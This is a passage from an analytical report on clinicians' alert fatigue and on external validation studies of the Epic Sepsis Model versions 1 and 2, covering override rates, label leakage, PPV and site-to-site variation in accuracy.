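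Repeated alerts are hard to interpret for the same reason. When clinicians had overridden the first reminder for a patient, they overrode later repeats 87.9% of the time, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted the first one. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58.4%. A clinician who had a good reason to reject an alert in March probably still has it in June. Overload could explain the effect of repeats, because repeats take effort to clear, but learned distrust could explain it at least as well, because most repeats are uninformative. Ancker and colleagues group uninformative alerts under overload but mention probability matching as a possible mechanism.

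The drug alerts showed a similar but weaker pattern, and acceptance was so close to zero that it could hardly fall further. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of them and physicians 0.2%, a gap that remained after adjusting for patient complexity. The researchers suggest that nurse practitioners may follow guidelines more closely, or may have less training in pharmacology and so benefit more from the advice.

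### Does the response fade with time?

To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues tracked the monthly rates at which 46 clinicians accepted six new reminders. These were the only reminders introduced during the study that stayed in use for at least six months and reached at least ten clinicians five or more times each. Acceptance of one, for flu vaccination in patients over 65, peaked early and then declined, probably because patients who came in later in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for about six months and then slowly declined, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

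This is some evidence against a rapid fade, but it is not very strong. Six reminders is a small sample. The clinicians were also already receiving thousands of reminders a year, so if that volume had dulled their attention, their response rate to a new reminder would have started low and had little room to fall.

By contrast, Embi and Leonard's *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (2012) found that physicians responded less over time to alerts prompting them to refer patients to a clinical trial. The study followed 178 physicians for 36 weeks. They responded to about half of the alerts at first, and the response rate fell by 2.7% in each successive period. Ancker and colleagues describe this as 2.7% a week, but Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials* gives the period as two weeks, which fits the other numbers better. A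 weekly fall of 2.7% would have cut the response rate from 50% to below 20% by the end, but it was still around 35%.

Something other than desensitisation may explain the decline. Fierce Healthcare reports 907 alerts in total, which is about five per physician, or one every seven weeks. Physicians seem unlikely to have become numb to something they saw so rarely. Embi and Leonard also found that referrals fell from about 33% of alerts to 9%, a much faster decline than in responses. Physicians may have referred their suitable and willing patients early on, or they may have learned to distrust the alert because it seldom led to an enrolment. The trial's randomisation doesn't help distinguish between these explanations, because the decline is a comparison of the same physicians at different times.

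Both studies would miss slower changes. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* covers 993 doctors at a large hospital in Seoul who received 2.7 million drug alerts over 18 months. The alerts appeared as text beneath the order rather than as pop-ups. The trend in overrides turned upward at about month 12, and doctors' override rates were on average 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. Rates rose more among doctors who received more alerts, and more among trainees than professors. But the system also fired alerts more often after the first year, so doctors may have been reacting to a heavier load or worse alerts rather than to long exposure.

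The factors that affect clinicians' use of decision support seem to change over time. *A systematic review of clinicians’ acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele et al., 2025) covered 67 papers on hospital systems and found that factors specific to the individual clinician, such as habit, trust and confidence, came up more often after a system's first six months. Almost half of the evaluations took place before then, so evidence is limited for the later period, when desensitisation would have had the most time to develop.

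### The number of alerts and the number worth reading

Van der Sijs and colleagues found no relationship between the number of alerts and the override rate across the studies in their 2006 review, and Ancker and colleagues cite a later hospital study by Bryant and colleagues that also found none. This suggests that overload is not simply a matter of volume. However, Bryant's study was poorly suited to detecting a relationship because clinicians at its two hospitals overrode 93% of alerts, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, which left little room for more alerts to raise the rate. Comparisons between hospitals also mix the effect of volume with differences in software, patients and alert rules.

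Rayo and Moffatt-Bruce (2015) reach a similar conclusion about clinical alarms in *Alarm system management*. They report that the literature does not support the total rate of alarms as a direct cause of poor response. Studies most often link response to informativeness, roughly the proportion of alarms that correctly signal a specific event. This is what we would expect if clinicians learn to distrust uninformative alarms.

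Alert volume can still matter in itself. Ancker and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which public health agencies sent messages to clinicians by email, fax or text. Each additional message per week reduced by 41% the odds that a recipient would remember the content. They also cite a chart review of warfarin interaction alerts in which only the number of non-critical alerts arriving at the same time was associated with inappropriate overrides. The review is especially relevant because it examined inappropriate overrides, while most of the evidence concerns overrides of any kind.

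These findings are easier to reconcile if we separate the yearly number of alerts from the number that arrive in one visit. The yearly total appears to matter little, but clinicians seem to respond less when they get several alerts in one visit, most of them not worth reading. Overload and learned distrust would both produce this pattern, and the evidence for each is stronger than the evidence for desensitisation. None of the clinical studies above can separate overload from distrust, because none changed an alert's accuracy while keeping the number of alerts constant, as the 1995 experiment did with students.

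### Where attention fails

Newton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors from 10 Australian hospitals between August 2024 and March 2025. The doctors described three different ways alerts failed to get through.

Clinicians did not notice some alerts, mainly passive ones but also pop-ups, which one doctor called "part of the furniture". He expected that at some point he would overlook a notice that a patient's medicines were about to expire.

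The doctors recognised many other alerts without reading them, from the title, colour or layout, and cancelled them within moments. Often they had read the alert carefully the first time, decided that it didn't apply to them, and dismissed it whenever it reappeared. Many did not feel fatigued by this and considered it efficient. It probably is, as long as they identify the alert correctly. But some systems display allergy and interaction alerts in nearly the same format, so a doctor who goes by appearance may dismiss the wrong one, as may have happened at UCSF.

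Other alerts took too much effort. Doctors had to figure out what the alert meant, whether it mattered for this patient and which button to press, and some said nobody had ever told them how to respond. The interviewees consistently described this as tiring. Some eventually gave up and began to override such alerts quickly.

Response times would not show how a doctor is evaluating alerts. A doctor who dismisses an alert quickly may be skimming efficiently or may have given up, and one who pauses for a long time may be thinking carefully or may be confused.

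All three explanations of alert fatigue appear in these accounts, sometimes from the same person. Doctors described overload, with up to ten alerts in one encounter on top of pagers, phone calls and WhatsApp messages, and one said his fatigue came in waves when the hospital was busy. One doctor said constant repetition had a "boy who cried wolf" effect, and another had become suspicious of alerts in general, which suggests that distrust of bad alerts can spread to good ones. Others described desensitisation, in which early anxiety about alerts wore off, returned when a doctor changed roles or made a mistake, and then wore off again. Few said the number of alerts was a problem unless they were repetitive, irrelevant or came all at once, which agrees with the New York data.

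The interviews also point to a cause outside the three explanations. New doctors learned what to ignore by watching colleagues click through alerts and complain about them, and they felt pressure to look efficient. Several paid less attention when an alert went to a whole team, because responsibility was shared, or when a senior doctor had already told them what to prescribe. In such cases a doctor may dismiss a type of alert before learning firsthand whether it's accurate.

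Newton and colleagues studied twenty volunteers, some recruited through the researchers' own contacts, so the findings can show that these experiences occur but not how common they are. The researchers did not compare the accounts with system logs, and doctors cannot easily report alerts they never noticed. As far as the researchers know, all the alerts were rule-based. They suggest that more accurate alerts from artificial intelligence could have the opposite effect, with busy doctors accepting the advice automatically.

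### Is "alert fatigue" a useful concept?

Writers use "alert fatigue" for all of these mechanisms and define it in incompatible ways. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* quotes a definition based on declining response to a particular type of alert after repeated exposure, which is desensitisation, the mechanism that the New York study did not find. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review, makes high override rates part of the definition, so it becomes circular to say that alert fatigue causes overrides. By that definition, the hospitals in Riyadh would have severe alert fatigue even though reviewers approved four-fifths of the overrides they sampled. The review also credits Ancker and colleagues with a model in which heavy alerting pushes clinicians from analytical into intuitive thinking, but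 they tested two separate mechanisms and found support for one.

Other researchers object that the word "fatigue" directs attention to the clinician when the alert is at fault. Ohio State University's page on Rayo's research is headed "The problem isn't 'alarm fatigue', it's alarms' low informativeness". If 95 of every 100 warnings are wrong, a clinician who ignores most of them isn't tired, and telling her to be more vigilant won't help. This argument is mostly right about the drug alerts in the previous section, where reviewers often agreed with the clinician's decision to override. But it doesn't explain everything the Australian doctors described. Even an accurate alert can go unread when the doctor receiving it is covering several wards at the end of a night shift.

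Under Ray and colleagues' test, true fatigue should weaken responses to every type of alert about equally. This would exclude much of what these doctors call fatigue, since they were all tired of only particular types of alert, or only at particular times. The New York clinicians would also fail the test, since they accepted about a fifth of reminders and almost no drug alerts. The test seems to capture only one form of alert fatigue, the kind that spreads from bad alerts to all alerts. A doctor who has stopped reading kidney warnings is a problem for a hospital even if she still reads the others.

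Better measurement would help more than a better definition. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, a study of an emergency department, notes that estimating the effect of fatigue would require tools such as eye trackers, which can measure whether a physician looked at the alert. Newton and colleagues recommend asking clinicians about their experience as well as analysing logs. But self-reports have errors too. *Provider use of and attitudes towards an active clinical alert* (Feblowitz, Henkin and colleagues, 2013) found only a moderate correlation between how often clinicians thought they accepted an alert and how often they did.

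## What outside tests of the first Epic Sepsis Model found

If clinicians respond to an alert about as often as it proves right, a sepsis alert's accuracy affects both which patients it finds and how carefully staff read the next alert. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model (ESM v1) before outside researchers had tested it adequately. In most of the later tests, it performed much worse than Epic had reported. One test suggests that much of its apparent accuracy came from data that clinicians enter once they already suspect sepsis.

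### How version 1 works and how it spread

Epic developed ESM v1 from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model is a penalised logistic regression, which converts the weighted total of its inputs into a risk between 0 and 1:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−total)), where total = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

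Each x is an input, such as the patient's age or a laboratory value, and each b is a weight estimated from past records. "Penalised" means that the fitting procedure discourages large weights, so an input keeps one only if it improves the predictions enough. This makes the formula less likely to pick up quirks of the records it came from. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, a study of version 2, describes the version 1 weights as static, so a hospital in Houston used the same weights as one in Michigan.

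The Epic model's inputs include demographic, radiology, laboratory and medication data (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*). The medication data include antibiotics, which turned out to be very important. The model updates its score every 15 or 20 minutes (published descriptions differ). Epic suggested an alert threshold between 5 and 8, and the operations committee at the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6 (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*).

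The model spread with Epic's health record software. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) cites a statement by Epic's chief executive that the company's software serves 54% of patients in the United States. Not every hospital with the software uses the sepsis model, but each can use Epic's models as supplied, and most hospitals want some kind of sepsis alert. More than half of the health systems in a US survey reported using electronic alerts, and nearly all of those had one for sepsis, according to Healthcare Innovation.

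Hospitals had little independent information about the model's accuracy. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, from three sites, in a model brief that only its customers could open.

### How treatment records can flatter a model

Epic used billing codes to identify which past patients had sepsis when it built the model, according to the Michigan researchers who later tested it. Hospital coders assign these codes from clinicians' notes, so a patient usually gets a sepsis code only if a clinician recognised the sepsis. The model also uses antibiotic orders as an input, and clinicians order antibiotics when they suspect an infection. It is therefore partly using a doctor's suspicion to predict the same doctor's diagnosis. Kamran and colleagues use the term label leakage for predictions that depend on a clinician having already recognised the condition.

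Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2 pm and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. At 2.15 pm the model receives the antibiotic order, and the patient's score rises from 4 to 9. At 5 pm the patient's test results meet the formal criteria for sepsis. A researcher who counts every score before 5 pm would credit the model with predicting sepsis almost three hours early, even though the score rose only after the doctor had suspected it and ordered treatment.

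Another patient might be just as sick without anyone noticing. Without an antibiotic order the score stays at 4, and without a diagnosis in the notes there is no billing code. A test based on billing codes would count this patient as someone without sepsis whom the model correctly didn't flag. The model would then get credit for both patients even though it wouldn't have helped either of them.

A label based on vital signs and laboratory results would catch some patients like the second one. It would not help with the first, because the order still comes before the criteria are met. For that case, a researcher has to ignore every score after the clinician has acted.

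### The 2021 Michigan study

A University of Michigan team that included Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh published the best-known test of ESM v1 in 2021. They examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults at the university's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a patient as septic if the record met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if it contained a sepsis diagnosis code together with two SIRS criteria and one sign of organ dysfunction, all within six hours. By that definition, 2,552 hospitalisations (6.6%) involved sepsis. According to Kamran and colleagues, the team left out hospitalisations in which the model could have alerted staff, so alerts could not have influenced treatment.

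The AUROC was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64), well below Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83. Readers can rebuild the full table of counts at a threshold of 6 from the published totals.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model's sensitivity was 33% and its specificity was 83%. NEJM Journal Watch reported that it missed 67% of sepsis cases and that its positive predictive value was only 12%. The model flagged 6,971 patients. A random selection of that many would have included about 463 with sepsis, so the model found less than twice as many cases as chance would.

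At a positive predictive value of 12%, clinicians would need to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, provided they check each patient only once. But a score can stay above the threshold for hours. If clinicians re-examined patients every time the score exceeded 6, looking for sepsis that would begin in the next four hours, they would need 109 evaluations for each case, according to Patient Safety Solutions, which summarised the study. The second figure is higher because it counts repeated scores and requires the alert to be timely, so the burden depends heavily on how a hospital sets up its alerts.

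Only 183 of the 843 flagged patients with sepsis had not received timely antibiotics. These 183 made up 7% of all the patients with sepsis. Clinicians would have been alerted to an infection they were already treating in the other 660.

The model produced 6,971 alerts, or about 38 for each of the 183 septic patients whose treatment it might have sped up. If a check took five minutes, 38 checks would take a little over three hours, and many hospitals would accept that for a chance to treat one case of sepsis sooner. But this calculation assumes that clinicians would check the 38th alert as carefully as the first, and the evidence on drug alerts and reminders suggests that they wouldn't. It also assumes that the alert would have come early enough to make a difference for all 183 patients.

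The Michigan researchers criticised the hospitals' dependence on "confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents". An accompanying editorial, *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short* (Habib, Lin and Grant, 2021), argued for external validation and, according to Patient Safety Solutions, for open models over proprietary "black box" ones. Openness would help with checking, but outsiders tested ESM v1 without seeing its formula, using the scores and patient records that any hospital running the model already had.

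### Epic's reply and the dispute over definitions

Epic disputed the findings. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients. Attending physicians and nurses would need a higher threshold, which would produce fewer false alarms.

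A higher threshold would have reduced the 6,128 false alarms, but it would also have missed more than the 67% of sepsis cases that the model already missed. The threshold used, 6, was within the range Epic recommended. The choice of threshold does not affect the AUROC, so it cannot explain the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures.

Epic also pointed to a study of about 11,500 patients at Prisma Health, a hospital group in South Carolina. According to Healthcare Innovation, the study associated the model with 4% lower mortality. Cull, Brevetta and colleagues (2023) later published a Prisma evaluation that assessed the model as a screening tool and tested whether the alert system was associated with patients' outcomes. Such associations are hard to interpret because hospitals often retrain staff when they introduce a sepsis alert. An alert can also lead clinicians to diagnose milder cases, which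 lowers the death rate among diagnosed patients even if nobody's treatment improves. The Cleveland trial of ESM v1 avoided these problems by randomising patients.

On the AUROC, the Michigan team's explanation for the gap was mostly about definitions. Singh told the university, in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, that Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis but that the two sides define the onset and timing of sepsis differently. Epic's label relied on billing codes and put the onset at the time a clinician intervened. Singh considered billing codes alone imprecise and not meaningful to hospitals or patients. (Ostermayer and colleagues describe Epic's label differently, as based on lactic acid values.)

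Both sides could therefore have calculated their numbers correctly. Epic's test measured how well the model predicted which patients clinicians would treat for sepsis, while the Michigan test measured how well it predicted which patients would meet a set of clinical criteria. The Michigan test seems closer to what hospitals want from an alert, because patients whose sepsis goes unrecognised receive no treatment for it that the model could predict. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that the results for version 2 varied substantially with the definition. That makes it hard to say how much of the gap for version 1 was due to the definition and how much to differences between Michigan's patients and those in Epic's data.

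### Scoring the model before treatment starts

Kamran and colleagues tested for leakage directly, using 77,582 hospitalisations at the same Michigan hospital from October 2018 to December 2020. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 (4.9%) of them. For each hospitalisation, they took the model's highest score up to a cutoff time, and they varied that cutoff. Their evidence that a clinician had begun to suspect sepsis was the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (lactate is a blood marker that can rise when organs are under stress).

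| Scores counted | AUROC | PPV at threshold 6 | Sensitivity at threshold 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Scores before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The same model tested on the same patients can look good, poor or useless depending on the cutoff time for including its scores. Kamran and colleagues note that other institutions had reported strong performance using every score from a stay. Scores after sepsis onset are high partly because the patient is visibly ill and clinicians are already treating them. A hospital could easily make the mistake of including these scores when checking its own model, because using all the data seems thorough.

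In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, clinicians ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before. The first order was most often a lactate test (47.1% of cases). When the researchers counted only the model's scores from before a given type of order, the AUROC fell most for blood cultures, to 0.53, and barely fell for fluids, to 0.61. This fits the leakage explanation, since doctors tend to order cultures when they strongly suspect infection.

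An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing, but it probably doesn't mean that the model ranked patients backwards. Half of the septic patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, and clinicians had usually acted before then, so for most of these patients the highest score came from at most about 15. A typical patient without sepsis stayed for 86 hours, and more than 250 scores counted if nobody ordered any of the listed tests or treatments. The highest of 250 scores tends to be higher than the highest of 15, which would lower the AUROC even for a model with some skill.

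The researchers' comparison with a simpler model supports this reading. They built a baseline from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, leaving out anything that reflected clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 before the sepsis criteria were met to 0.51 before treatment, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15. Because the baseline could not have learned from treatment orders, the difference of about 0.06 is a better rough estimate of what Epic's model gained from them than the full 0.15.

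The PPV of 5% is still a problem for a hospital, because patients who stay longer have more chances to set off a false alarm. Among patients whom the model flagged before clinicians had done anything, about 5% developed sepsis, almost exactly the rate in the whole group. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a PPV of around 60% might balance alert fatigue against better decisions. ESM v1's PPV was far below that even when they counted every score.

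### Two emergency departments in Houston

Both of these studies come from Michigan, whose hospital treats unusually complex patients. Ostermayer and colleagues tested the model at Ben Taub and Lyndon B. Johnson, two county hospitals in Houston that serve mostly Hispanic and Black patients with lower incomes. Their data cover all 145,885 adult visits to the two emergency departments in 2023. Throughout the year, a pop-up alert appeared when a doctor or nurse opened the chart of a patient whose score had reached 6.

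The researchers defined sepsis as a rise of at least 2 points in SOFA score in a patient with orders for blood cultures and antibiotics. The pop-up appeared in 7,183 visits (4.9%). The table shows how the results depend on when sepsis must begin for an alert to count as correct.

| | Sepsis within 6 hours after the alert | Sepsis at any time in the stay |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 550 | 2,253 |
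| False alerts | 6,633 | 4,930 |
| PPV | 7.6% | 31.4% |
| Sensitivity | 14.7% | 41.5% |

The columns differ because of 1,703 patients who had both an alert and sepsis, but whose alert did not come in the six hours before the sepsis began. Some alerts came after it had begun, and others would have come more than six hours before. The 6-hour analysis counts all 1,703 as patients without sepsis. This makes the PPV lower than a clinician would have found it, because someone who opened the chart of a patient already in sepsis would not have considered the alert false. It also makes the sensitivity look higher. Another 3,180 patients had sepsis but no alert. In all, 5,433 patients had sepsis, and only 10% of them had an alert in the six hours before it began.

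The median lead time was 0 minutes because about half of the alerts for septic patients came after the sepsis had begun. The researchers say the other half, 1,126 alerts, came within six hours before onset, which is hard to reconcile with the 550 in their table. They conclude that the pop-up gave doctors little help.

On the whole-stay measure, the Houston results look much better than Michigan's. Sepsis occurred in 3.7% of all Houston visits but in 31.4% of those with an alert, more than eight times the overall rate. In Michigan, the rate among patients with an alert was less than twice the overall rate. Part of the difference may be real, since emergency departments see many people with minor complaints who are easy to tell apart from septic patients. But the Houston analysis also counted alerts that appeared after sepsis had begun, and Michigan's 0.87 shows how much late scores can inflate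 a model's apparent accuracy. The Houston definition of sepsis also required cultures and antibiotics. Orders for these can raise the score, and the pop-up may itself have prompted them. The researchers acknowledge both effects.

They also compared the model with a random alert, which had a similar specificity, about 95%. This comparison is not very informative, because an alert that fires at random for 5% of patients stays silent for about 95% of those without sepsis, and specificity doesn't measure how many patients with sepsis an alert detects.

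### Nine hospitals with the same formula

Patrick Lyons and colleagues tested the model on more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals in one network. Their 2023 research letter doesn't report each hospital's AUROC, but they sent those figures to Patel, Crusco and colleagues, who published them in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026).

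| Hospital | Encounters | Share with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |

The model's AUROC was below Epic's range at all nine hospitals. It did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The sepsis rate doesn't directly affect the AUROC, so a more likely explanation is that patients without sepsis at these hospitals look more like patients with it. For example, someone having chemotherapy may have a fever, an abnormal white cell count and a prescription for antibiotics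 without being septic.

Hospitals A and B had the lowest AUROCs and the highest sepsis rates. Multiplying each hospital's encounters by its sepsis rate shows that these two had nearly 60% of the network's sepsis cases, so most septic patients were at hospitals where the model was little better than guessing. Neither an average across the nine hospitals nor a trial run at hospital C would show this.

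### Alert volumes as COVID-19 arrived

A model's alert burden can also change from month to month at the same hospital. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused its ESM alerts because nurses reported too many of them. For *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021), Wong, Cao and colleagues collected scores from 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan, to see whether the alert volume supported the nurses' reports. They set the alert threshold at 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

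| Timing relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Some of the rise in the last column occurred because hospitals cancelled planned operations, which left fewer and sicker patients. But if the only change had been fewer patients who never triggered alerts, the number of alerts would have stayed at about 953 a day. Instead, it rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%.

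The researchers didn't test whether the alerts were accurate. COVID-19 can cause organ dysfunction, so many of the patients may have met the definition of sepsis. The alerts could still have been unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their responses around bacterial infections, which antibiotics can treat. A prompt to consider sepsis does little for patients already known to have a viral illness. The nurses were therefore probably right about the burden, whether or not the model had become less accurate. The nurses at Michigan also got a response within weeks, much sooner than a formal validation study could have produced one.

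### The Northwell meta-analysis

Patel and colleagues, most of them at Northwell Health in New York, combined the published tests of Epic's prediction tools. They searched for studies from January 2018 to August 2025 and included 22, covering more than 2.3 million patients. They estimated average accuracy with a random-effects model, which allows a tool's true accuracy to differ from site to site.

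| Epic tool | Studies | Pooled AUROC (95% confidence interval) | AUROC reported by Epic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index | 7 | 0.79 (0.76–0.80) | 0.80 |
| End-of-Life Care Index | 3 | 0.76 (0.67–0.83) | 0.89 |
| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 0.70 (0.68–0.73) | 0.73 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 3 | 0.65 (0.61–0.70) | 0.76–0.83 |
| Patient no-show | 2 | 0.62 (0.54–0.68) | 0.77 |

The sepsis model had one of the largest shortfalls, while the Deterioration Index, which predicts intensive care transfers and deaths on the ward, performed almost exactly as Epic had reported. A general explanation, such as Epic testing all its models too generously, is therefore less convincing. Patel and colleagues suggest several possible causes for the shortfalls, including overfitting to the development data, different patients, changes over time and different thresholds, though different thresholds can't explain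 a lower AUROC.

The total of 922,754 patients overstates the evidence behind the pooled figure for sepsis. The nine hospitals that Lyons and colleagues studied account for 87% of those patients. The other two studies cover overlapping dates at one Michigan hospital, so the analysis counts many hospitalisations twice. In effect, it covers two health systems. It also uses only the 0.62 from Kamran and colleagues, who also reported 0.87 and 0.47 for the same patients. And it leaves out at least one favourable test, since Tuttle and colleagues report external validations ranging from 0.47 to 0.83 and no site in the meta-analysis exceeds 0.72.

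Results varied so much between sites, from 0.54 to 0.72, that the pooled 0.65 is a poor guide to what a single hospital can expect. I², which estimates how much of the variation reflects real differences rather than chance, was 99.7% for the sepsis model. Very large studies raise I² because their results are so precise that even small differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences here were large.

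Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run such a model silently on their own patients first, to budget for continued monitoring and to retrain the model on local data where possible. According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson agreed with the advice about local validation but said that the studies mostly covered first-generation models. All three studies of the sepsis tool did test version 1. The spokesperson pointed to the 2026 validation of version 2, the current model, at four health systems. In that study, Wong and colleagues found an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, but also a low PPV and a high alert burden.

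## The second Epic model and the arithmetic of false alarms

Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model (ESM v2) ranks patients by risk much better than version 1, and outside tests have mostly matched the accuracy Epic claims for it. Yet at the four health systems Wong and colleagues studied, 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged did not develop sepsis. This is mostly because sepsis is rare, so a somewhat better model would still raise mostly false alarms. The number of false alarms per case is also several times higher when researchers evaluate each score instead of each hospital stay.

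### What Epic changed

Epic trained version 2 on the Sepsis-3 criteria instead of billing codes. The inputs still include medicines the patient has received, so it is still worth testing whether the model relies on treatment that clinicians have already started.

Epic also replaced the formula with decision trees. In version 1, a given white cell count adds the same amount to the total whatever else is in the chart. Each tree in version 2 is a series of yes-or-no questions, so the effect of one answer can depend on the others. For example, a low white cell count could raise the score for most patients but have little effect on it for someone having chemotherapy. According to Tuttle and colleagues, Epic chose version 2's 66 features from 900 candidate variables.

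Hospitals can also tune version 2 on their own records. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes how Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States, did this. Epic fixed the model's structure and list of inputs. Local staff matched each input to the corresponding field in their record and trained the model on about 250,000 adult encounters from the first five months of 2023. They then ran it silently on later patients.

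Epic advises hospitals to disregard the scores during a patient's first hour unless a complete blood count has come back, because without one, early scores vary too much to be useful.

According to Epic, the 731 hospitals using version 2 in August 2025 belonged to 95 health care organisations, while more than 100 organisations were still using version 1. In May 2025, 78 organisations were using version 2 and 125 were using version 1. An organisation can be one hospital or a large network, so we can't tell from these numbers how many hospitals remained on version 1. But it was clearly still in wide use four years after the Michigan study criticised it.

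### Four health systems

Wong and colleagues collected 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. Michigan and OHSU each contributed one large academic hospital, Emory contributed six academic and community hospitals, and MetroHealth is a safety-net hospital, serving many patients with little or no insurance. Each site tuned version 2 before switching it on. Version 2 then triggered the real alerts while version 1 kept scoring the same patients in the background.

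The researchers ignored every score recorded after a patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold so that the model flagged 60% of the stays in which sepsis developed.

| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Share with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
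| Threshold that flags 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis, flagged cases | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

Epic had told the researchers that its own tests gave an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. Version 2 scored just below that range at Michigan and within or above it at the other sites, whereas version 1 had scored well below Epic's figures in most outside tests.

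Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25 would have caught less than 60% of the sepsis cases at Michigan and more than 60% at Emory, where it would also have raised more false alarms. The same score can therefore mean different things at different hospitals, so a hospital can't safely copy another's threshold.

The exclusions also inflate the 60%. The researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival without a blood count, because the model had no usable score for them. This is reasonable for testing prediction, since nobody could have warned of these cases much earlier and clinicians had probably recognised many already. But a hospital may want to know what share of all its sepsis cases the model catches in advance. If the excluded cases count as missed, that share falls from 60% to about 42% at Michigan, 48% at MetroHealth, 51% at OHSU and 54% at Emory.

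Version 2 beat version 1 at every site and every threshold. Version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and, at 60% sensitivity, a PPV of 7% to 14%. Both models scored the same patients against the same label, so differences in patients or definitions can't explain the gap. Some of it may still come from how the comparison was set up. Version 2 had been tuned to each site and version 1 had not, though this is hard to call unfair, since a hospital choosing version 2 would get the same advantage. Epic had also trained version 2 on Sepsis-3, the label used in the test. And because only version 2 raised alerts, it could have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that make a patient count as septic. The researchers found no change in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes this less of a concern.

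### Does version 2 still follow the doctors?

Version 1 lost all its predictive value at Michigan when researchers counted only scores from before clinicians began to act. Wong and colleagues tested version 2 in a similar way, counting only scores from before each septic patient's first order for antibiotics, lactate or a body fluid culture. The AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Among the septic patients the model flagged, the median alert came 1.4 hours before the first such order at Emory and 7.1 hours before it at Michigan.

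*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that, at Mass General Brigham, the model lost no accuracy for Sepsis-3 when the researchers dropped scores from after the first order for cultures or antibiotics. This result was almost guaranteed, because the study dated the onset of Sepsis-3 from the first qualifying culture or antibiotic and so had already dropped nearly all of those scores. The more informative test used the first lactate order as the cutoff, and the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. A measure of precision rose at the same time, so the restriction probably also changed the mix of patients.

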